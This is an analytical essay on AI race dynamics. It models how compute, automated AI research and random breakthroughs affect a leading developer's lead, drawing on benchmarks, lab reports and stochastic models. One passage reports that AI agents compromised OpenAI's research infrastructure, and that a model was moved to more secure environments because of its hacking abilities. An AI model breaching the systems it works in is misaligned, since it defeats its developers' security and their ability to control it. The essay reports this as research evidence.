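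The leader is also unlikely to have ten times as much compute as its closest competitors. Suppose that three developers at the frontier have equal compute and six followers have a tenth as much each. Under the square-root rule, the leader has a 20% chance of being first, the other two frontier developers together have 41%, and the six followers together have 39%. One of the three frontier incumbents would probably make the discovery, but it is unlikely to be the leader.

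### How good the AI researchers are

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It tests "experimental taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data, training language models and defending a model against hostile prompts.

The model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. The first model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

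A model's compute multiplier compares the chip-hours it needs to reach a given score with the chip-hours the best human expert needs. If the expert needs 40 and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

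These results also suggest how much a better model helps research. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 the best Chinese model was about five points behind the leader, so a laboratory relying on it might need twice as much compute for the same result. Combined with a tenfold advantage in chips, this would give the leader the equivalent of 20 times as much compute. Under the square-root rule, its chance of being first would rise from 76% to 82% against one rival, and from 39% to 47% against five. The difference would be negligible between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models were roughly tied in mid-November.

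Once a leader sells access to its automated AI researchers, rivals can use them too, although the leader's terms may restrict this. The leader's exclusive advantage therefore lies mainly in its unreleased models.

TasteVal probably overstates how useful these models are in real research, because every task comes with a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

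The acceleration also depends on what one measures. If one compares only the final scores, not how quickly each model reached them, performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Because each run used one chip, the multiplier measures how much sooner a researcher gets a result on the same hardware. A large data centre mainly lets a developer run more experiments in parallel, which is less useful when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

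### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

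Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to its models but acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot yet design and build their own successors. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work but that AI companies give it access to their models.

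*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings. After spending 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

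Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company seems to have crossed it already. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) In its stock-market filing, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

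Faster research at one company would give it a growing lead only if its rivals had not sped up similarly. OpenAI was roughly tied with Anthropic in mid-November, which suggests that Anthropic's faster research had not put it out of OpenAI's reach.

A leader may also have to slow down work on its strongest models. For two weeks in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra, its best model, to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the week after the restriction, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers switched to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

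### Whether AI will find a new paradigm or refine the present one

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. They had another model sort these into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of published components, submissions that changed a component's structure, and submissions with a component new to the literature. None belonged in the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones.

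The human experts invented nothing either, so the test does not show that people are better at inventing. Lack of compute alone cannot explain the result, since 40 hours on an H100 is roughly enough to repeat every experiment in the transformer paper. But participants were trying to get good scores, and the best submissions got them without novel ideas.

TasteVal also gives every researcher a fixed problem, whereas finding a paradigm may depend on choosing an unusual problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested how well models design studies and choose questions in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If models have the same weakness in AI research, a leader could use thousands of them to run well-designed studies of the wrong problem.

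Researchers disagree about whether AI can get past this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would overcome.

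One professor who saw no obstacle described automated research as "a humongous search" through the choices that affect a model's performance. Such a search should improve the current method, but it can find a different method only if that method is among the options. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. The student did expect that within a year or two AI would find ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient.

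Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can generate any number of ideas. Google's failure to recognise the importance of the transformer supports this concern. If a model is bad at judging which ideas matter, running more copies of it may not help much.

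The interviews help explain why participants disagreed but are weaker evidence about who is right. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Staff at frontier companies had seen more of the recent progress, but people who expect such progress are also more likely to work there. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that TasteVal measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

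### Forethought's model of a software-driven acceleration

Even if AI only refined the current method, it might do so very quickly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought models what happens after AI fully automates AI research. It assumes a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. It also assumes the company's compute stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods.

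With the model's central values, the growth rate of software follows this rule:

growth rate ∝ (AI labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5)^0.6 / software^0.25

The exponent 0.6 accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel. Dividing by software^0.25 accounts for improvements becoming harder to find as software gets better. AI labour grows in proportion to software, because better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.3 − 0.25), an increase of about 3.5%.

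This acceleration does not last, because returns shrink as software approaches a limit. With the central values, progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way there, measured in doublings. Forethought ran many simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
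| Doublings of software for each doubling of total research effort so far | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Doublings of the pace from doubling the number of parallel researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did.

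The 60% figure depends heavily on the first input, the size of the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would be enough to achieve that in one year, even if progress never accelerated again. The range Forethought chose gives a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. Forethought based the range on several methods, including a survey of five researchers, who estimated that overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times.

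The model extends smooth trends, so it cannot predict when a paradigm shift will happen or who will find it. Forethought acknowledges that superhuman AI might discover a radically new kind of progress, or that the current paradigm might stall soon after automation. The model therefore understates the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes. Forethought thinks that 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a major paradigm shift.

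### What this would do to a lag

Forethought's model has only one developer, but its equation can also be used to compare two. If both had equally good software, the one with ten times as many AI researchers would progress only twice as fast as the other. If it also had ten times as much experiment compute, it would progress about four times as fast.

Suppose the leader automates its research and then makes three years of progress in one year. A follower automates six months later and has to make the same progress.

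| Follower | Months it needs | Lag at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute as the leader, no copying | 12 | 6 months |
| A tenth of the compute, no copying | 48 | 42 months |
| A tenth of the compute, with copying that halves the time | 24 | 18 months |

In the first row, the capability gap widens but the lag stays the same. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, and by how much depends on what the follower can copy. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that a large compute advantage could matter far more after automation than it has so far.

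A new paradigm could interrupt this process, and automation would also bring it sooner. Suppose that five rivals would each take five years on average to find the new method independently. If discoveries come at random and the leader succeeds first, the first rival would follow a year later on average. If AI made everyone's research four times as fast, the leader's chance of being first would stay the same, but its expected head start would fall to three months. It could make as much progress in those three months as it would previously have made in a year, so its advantage in capability need not shrink.

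### Experiments, independent searchers and copying

Adding AI researchers is of limited use if they have to wait for experiments to run. Participants in 11 of the interviews mentioned compute as a constraint, and OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. That would help the developer with the most chips, which is not always the one with the best model, as Anthropic has shown.

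Thousands of copies of one model may also have similar ideas. The doctoral student in the interviews said that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the most valuable research ideas are exceptional. Several independent labs with different beliefs might therefore explore a wider range of ideas than a single lab with as much compute as all of them combined. Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, for example, are pursuing approaches that a leader focused on improving its current models might never try.

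Even if the leader finds the method first, rivals may soon have it too, because AI also makes copying faster. TasteVal tests whether a model can make progress on a fixed problem with a clear measure of success. A follower faces much the same task after a rival announces a breakthrough, because the follower knows what is possible and which scores to aim for. AI may therefore already be good at working out how another developer's paradigm works, even if it cannot yet invent one.

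Two mathematical results from 2026 offer limited evidence about how long AI discoveries remain exclusive. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

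OpenAI's proof relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that didn't need one, as Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. OpenAI was not alone in this research, whether people at two rival companies were making similar discoveries independently or an idea had passed between them.

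The other result is a faster method for multiplying large matrices, which OpenAI published in October. Outside researchers had proved it again by late November, as Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. But they had OpenAI's published work to start from, and checking a proof takes far less compute than training a frontier model. The case shows how quickly others can reproduce a published AI discovery, but gives little evidence about one that a company keeps secret.

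Secrecy may become more attractive as AI gets better at research. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Participants thought companies would want to protect their advantage and save scarce chips for their own research. Those who expected a release cited the need for revenue, and a few doubted that companies could keep such secrets, because employees move and rivals make the same discoveries. Automation might reduce the risk from departing employees, since a laboratory whose AI did most of the research would have fewer people who could take its methods to a rival.

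## How random breakthroughs should enter models of a lead

The effect of a breakthrough on a lead depends on how the lead would have changed without it. A leader's own research widens the lead, while the knowledge that leaks out helps the follower advance. Gan's model describes this balance without randomness, so it is a good place to start.

### A lead without luck

Suppose the leader's capability rises at speed v. The follower gains a each month from its own research, plus a share δ of the capability gap G, because it absorbs some of what the leader knows. The gap therefore changes at the rate

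dG/dt = v − a − δG

The follower has less to absorb as the gap narrows and more as it widens, so the gap settles where δG = v − a, at

G* = (v − a) / δ

Any departure from this resting gap shrinks by the same percentage every month. If the gap starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) e^(−δt)

Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so half of any departure disappears in ln 2 / 0.106, or about 6.5 months. Gan chose δ and the follower's research speed together so that the follower would start six months behind and need 12 months to catch a halted leader, rather than measuring how fast knowledge spreads. Both targets are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-month lag is close to the measured Chinese lag, but nobody has measured the catch-up time, because no leader has halted. The half-life depends heavily on these targets. In Gan's simplified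 version with constant speeds, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply a half-life of about three months, and an eight-month lag would imply 9.5 months.

The examples below use Gan's δ with constant speeds and measure capability in months of progress at the leader's original pace, so v is 1. A follower that rests six months behind then has a = 1 − 6 × 0.106, or about 0.36. It does roughly a third of the work itself and absorbs the rest. (In Gan's full scenario, where progress accelerates, the follower starts out doing only about a fifth.)

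### Where AI race models put chance

Other recent models of AI competition also leave luck out of research. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed between zero and one, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop for good, so a lead can arise only because one stops first. Chance does determine when a disaster happens and, in one extension, how soon a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

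Luck would complicate the agreements these papers study, because if a firm suddenly pulled ahead during a mutual slowdown, its rival could not easily tell whether the firm had broken the agreement or come up with a good idea.

Some models have randomness in other places. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two countries race to build artificial general intelligence whose economic value fluctuates, but this does not put either country ahead. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives developers different speeds and a chance of personal setbacks if they ignore safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each developer has one capability level for the whole race. The developer with the highest capability, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, wins, and nobody can catch up later.

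*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random, but only for a single developer. Economists' memoryless race model includes rivals and random discovery, but it ends with the first success. None of these models has two AI developers that make random breakthroughs and keep learning from each other.

### Adding breakthroughs as jumps

One can build a simple version from Gan's equation. Let G be positive when developer A leads and negative when B leads. Between breakthroughs the gap follows the equation above. A breakthrough of size S adds S to the gap if A makes it and subtracts S if B does. Breakthroughs arrive at random, at constant rates λ_A and λ_B a month, and knowledge flows equally fast to whoever is behind. In the long run,

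average gap = (v − a + λ_A E[S_A] − λ_B E[S_B]) / δ

variance = (λ_A E[S_A²] + λ_B E[S_B²]) / 2δ

where E means the average. The formulas follow from the way each jump fades. After t months, S e^(−δt) of a jump is left, which adds up to S/δ over time. Its square fades twice as fast, and adds up to S²/2δ.

Suppose developer A normally leads developer B by six months, and each makes one breakthrough every five years, worth 12 months of progress. The breakthroughs cancel out on average, so the mean gap is still six months. But its standard deviation is about 4.8 months, and B leads about 9% of the time.

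Now take a single breakthrough. B is resting six months behind, gains 12 months and is suddenly six months ahead. The gap is then

G(t) = 6 − 12e^(−0.106t)

which reaches zero after about 6.5 months. A then moves ahead again and ends up where it started. B has had half a year in front, which could be valuable, but the breakthrough has not changed who leads in the long run.

The assumption that A learns from B matters because, in Gan's equation, diffusion stops once the follower is ahead. With only its faster research, which gains 0.64 months of progress on B each month, A would still draw level, but it would take 9.4 months.

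### When a breakthrough changes speed instead

If the breakthrough instead makes B's research permanently faster, it changes the resting gap itself. If B's own speed rises from 0.36 to 1.64, the resting gap becomes (1 − 1.64) / 0.106, or −6, so B eventually settles six months ahead. Alternatively, the new method might be harder to copy than the old one. If that halves δ, the resting gap doubles to 12 months.

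| Months after the breakthrough | B jumps 12 months | B's research speeds up | Knowledge spreads half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B leads by 6.0 | A leads by 6.0 | A leads by 6.0 |
| 3 | B leads by 2.7 | A leads by 2.7 | A leads by 6.9 |
| 6.5 | Level | Level | A leads by 7.8 |
| 12 | A leads by 2.6 | B leads by 2.6 | A leads by 8.8 |
| 24 | A leads by 5.1 | B leads by 5.1 | A leads by 10.3 |
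| Eventually | A leads by 6 | B leads by 6 | A leads by 12 |

A jump in level has a large immediate effect that then fades, while a change in speed has a lasting effect that can't be seen on the first day. After 6.5 months the two developers are tied in either case, so the size of the gap at that point can't be used to distinguish a temporary reset from a permanent one.

(The gaps in the table are distances in capability. With B's faster research setting the pace, A would need only about 3.7 months to cover the final six.)

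Most speed gains would not be large enough to change the leader. B's own research has to become faster than A's, which in this example takes a 2.8-fold improvement. A 50% improvement would only reduce the resting gap from 6 months to 4.3. In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace when both have the same capability, so it would have to become 7.6 times as fast. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so a 7.6-fold speedup is equivalent to having 58 times as much compute.

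A change in δ, the rate at which knowledge spreads, cannot reverse the order by itself, because δ affects the size of the resting gap but not its sign. But Gan estimates that halving δ would lengthen the time needed to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. These figures assume that the leader halts at once, and the delay would be longer if the gap widened first.

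The reset also lasts only while B alone has the faster method. In the table, B needs 6.5 months to draw level, but rivals matched o1 within about four or five months. If B's method spread that quickly, B could lose its speed advantage before taking the lead.

### What makes breakthroughs more likely

If compute helps developers make breakthroughs, the developer with more compute should make more of them. Suppose A has ten times B's compute and, by the square-root rule, makes breakthroughs 3.16 times as often, while the total stays at two every five years. A's average lead rises from six months to about eight. The spread stays the same because it depends on the number of breakthroughs, not on who makes them.

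Past success might also make the next breakthrough more likely, as it does in Li and colleagues' model. Each improvement multiplies a developer's capability, and the next one arrives at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power ε. They use an illustrative value of 0.39 for ε, so doubling capability makes further improvements arrive 31% faster. A breakthrough therefore raises both a developer's capability and its rate of further improvement, so the breakthrough's effect need not fade.

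With this feedback, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, at which point the model breaks down. The date is random, and is far more uncertain if progress comes in a few large steps. The table applies Li and colleagues' formulas to two identical developers that learn nothing from each other, one of which starts six months late. In every row, capability initially grows at the same average rate, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

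| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Average wait for the first | Average time until growth runs away | Standard deviation | Chance that the late starter gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 17 months | 2 months | 3% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19 months | 7 months | 25% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25 months | 16 months | 37% |

A six-month head start is nearly decisive when research advances in small steps, but not when it depends on a few large ones. These dates are not forecasts. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of the returns to research whose 90% range includes values too low for runaway growth. They also prove that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in further research prevents growth from becoming infinite, though it can still be extremely fast.

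### How large the jumps are

The variance formula contains the square of the jump size, so a few very large breakthroughs add more to the variance than many ordinary ones. If nine breakthroughs in ten are worth four months and the tenth is worth 84, the average is still 12 months, but the standard deviation of the gap rises from 4.8 months to 10.6.

A few large breakthroughs seem to have produced most of the efficiency gains in language models. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Even among the changes whose benefits did not grow with scale, they found that a handful produced most of the gain and many contributed little. A model that gives every breakthrough the average size would therefore understate how far a lead can swing.

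How followers catch up determines how long a very large jump matters. In Gan's equation, half the excess disappears in 6.5 months, whether the excess is ten months or a hundred. *Long Time Asymptotics for the Stochastic Follow-the-Leader System* (Banerjee, Budhiraja and Imon, 2026) studies a line of particles in which only the front one moves independently. Each of the others jumps more often and further when the particle ahead is further away, so if the gap doubles, a follower closes half of it in about half the time.

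They prove that this keeps the variance of the gaps finite even when the variance of the leader's jumps is infinite, as long as the average jump is finite. It is an open question whether AI developers respond to a large gap in this way. A shock like ChatGPT brought rivals money and urgency, but a developer that is very far behind may lack the skills and chips to respond. The model also cannot represent a reset, because no particle ever passes the one in front.

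### When trailing players make large jumps

*A Toy Model of the Rat Race*, by ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner, is mainly about lead changes. At each step, one randomly chosen player moves forward. The leader advances by a random distance between zero and its lead over second place. Any other player advances by a random distance between zero and m times its gap to the leader. If m is below 1, nobody can overtake the leader. A trailing player's move takes it past the leader half the time if m is 2, and three-quarters of the time if m is 4.

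In a simplified version with two players, each move covers exactly half of the maximum distance, so the leader's move always makes the gap 1.5 times as large. The trailing player's move depends on m.

| m | A trailing player 10 behind ends up | Effect on the gap after one move each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 behind | Grows by 12.5% |
| 1 | 5 behind | Shrinks by 25% |
| 4 | 10 ahead | Grows by 50% |

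With small jumps, the leader pulls away. With medium jumps, the players converge. With large jumps, the lead changes every time the trailing player moves, but the gaps keep growing because each new leader lands well ahead of the old one.

In the full random version with two players, the typical gap shrinks when m is between about 0.60 and 3.39 and grows outside that range. In simulations with six players, the corresponding range was about 0.4 to 1.6. When m was just above the upper limit, the players hardly moved for long periods, then advanced in bursts with many lead changes.

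The average gap can be misleading in this model. If m is 3.2 in the simplified version, the average gap after 100 moves is about 130 times its starting size, but the typical gap has shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting size. The average is high because the gap becomes extremely large in a few runs. Studies that model an AI race should therefore report the range of leads and how often each developer is ahead, as well as the average.

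Evidence on the size of catch-up jumps in AI is thin. Taken literally, the coefficient of 0.48 that Raman and colleagues estimated from LMArena would correspond to m of about 1, since the average jump is half the maximum. That would put AI developers in the range where they converge, which fits the crowding at the top of LMArena. But the coefficient concerns individual skills, and part of it may reflect developers recovering from a weak model. The rat race model is also unrealistic because its leader slows down when rivals get close and stops if they draw level, whereas AI developers keep improving however close the race is.

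### Breakthroughs that everyone shares

A breakthrough that raises everyone's capability by the same amount at the same time does not change the gap. If rivals immediately get half the gain, B's 12-month jump brings it level with A instead of six months ahead, and the variance that breakthroughs add to the gap falls by three-quarters.

A shared change in speed, as in the parallel adoption case, is less neutral. If both developers' own research doubles in speed, v − a doubles, and so does the resting gap in capability. But the leader now covers that gap twice as fast, so the lag is still six months.

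Reasoning models may have had both effects. OpenAI's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index disappeared within seven months, as would happen if a jump faded. Meanwhile, the record score began rising more than twice as fast, as would happen if all the leading developers soon shared a gain in speed. One episode is not enough to confirm this, and OpenAI's and Google's models were also improving for other reasons.

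### Breakthroughs that come in clusters

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that records, meaning attempts that beat the previous best, came in bursts separated by long periods without any. They studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next. Constant arrival rates don't fit this pattern, because they imply that a breakthrough is no more likely just after the last one than at any other time.

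They explain this with a model of two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt replaces every component of a solution at random. An incremental attempt tries to improve one component of the best solution so far. After a success, incremental attempts move on to the next component, where improvement may be easier, so one record tends to lead to several more. Suppose there have been 10,000 attempts. If the last record came 100 attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least another 100 for the next record is about 50%. If it came 1,000 attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least another 1,000 is about 45%.

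Clusters make leads more variable if the same developer makes the whole series. Three four-month breakthroughs in quick succession are almost the same as one 12-month breakthrough, so the variance of the gap is three times as large as when the same number of breakthroughs are spread out at random. But if rivals can build on the first success, they may make the later ones and partly cancel its effect. Yin and Wang's evidence is limited here because they count attempts instead of months, and most of their records are far smaller than a paradigm shift.

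### What a few past shifts reveal about the rate

Suppose one counts three paradigm shifts in the ten years to the end of 2026: the transformer, the scaling of language models and reasoning training. If shifts arrive at random at a constant rate, the estimated rate is 0.3 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.88, or from one shift every 16 years to one every 14 months. The chance of at least one more in the next three years could be anywhere from 17% to 93%.

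That interval doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as a shift. Someone who regards reasoning training as ordinary engineering would count two shifts, and the interval would become 0.02 to 0.72. Starting the count in the year the transformer appeared also biases the estimate upwards, because it guarantees at least one shift.

The record is even less informative about who makes paradigm shifts. All three shifts came from developers with plenty of compute, but that is statistically compatible with such developers making as few as 29% of all shifts. Estimating the size of the jumps, or how often a shift changes speed as well as level, would mean dividing the same three cases further.

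More data on smaller advances would not necessarily show how often radical change occurs, because in Yin and Wang's model the long-run pattern of records is nearly the same whatever the proportion of radical attempts. It would also take time to notice if AI research had made breakthroughs more frequent. By Li and colleagues' formula, an observer who already knew the starting rate and how much faster it might grow would need to see about eight improvements that each doubled capability to detect the change with 95% reliability. After nine such improvements, less than a tenth of the originally expected time until runaway growth would remain.

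Modellers can at least run both ends of the interval instead of picking the middle. In the example with 12-month jumps and two developers who are equally likely to make them, the lead has a standard deviation of 1.9 months at the low rate, and B is ahead less than 2% of the time. At the high rate the standard deviation is 7 months, and B is ahead about 17% of the time.
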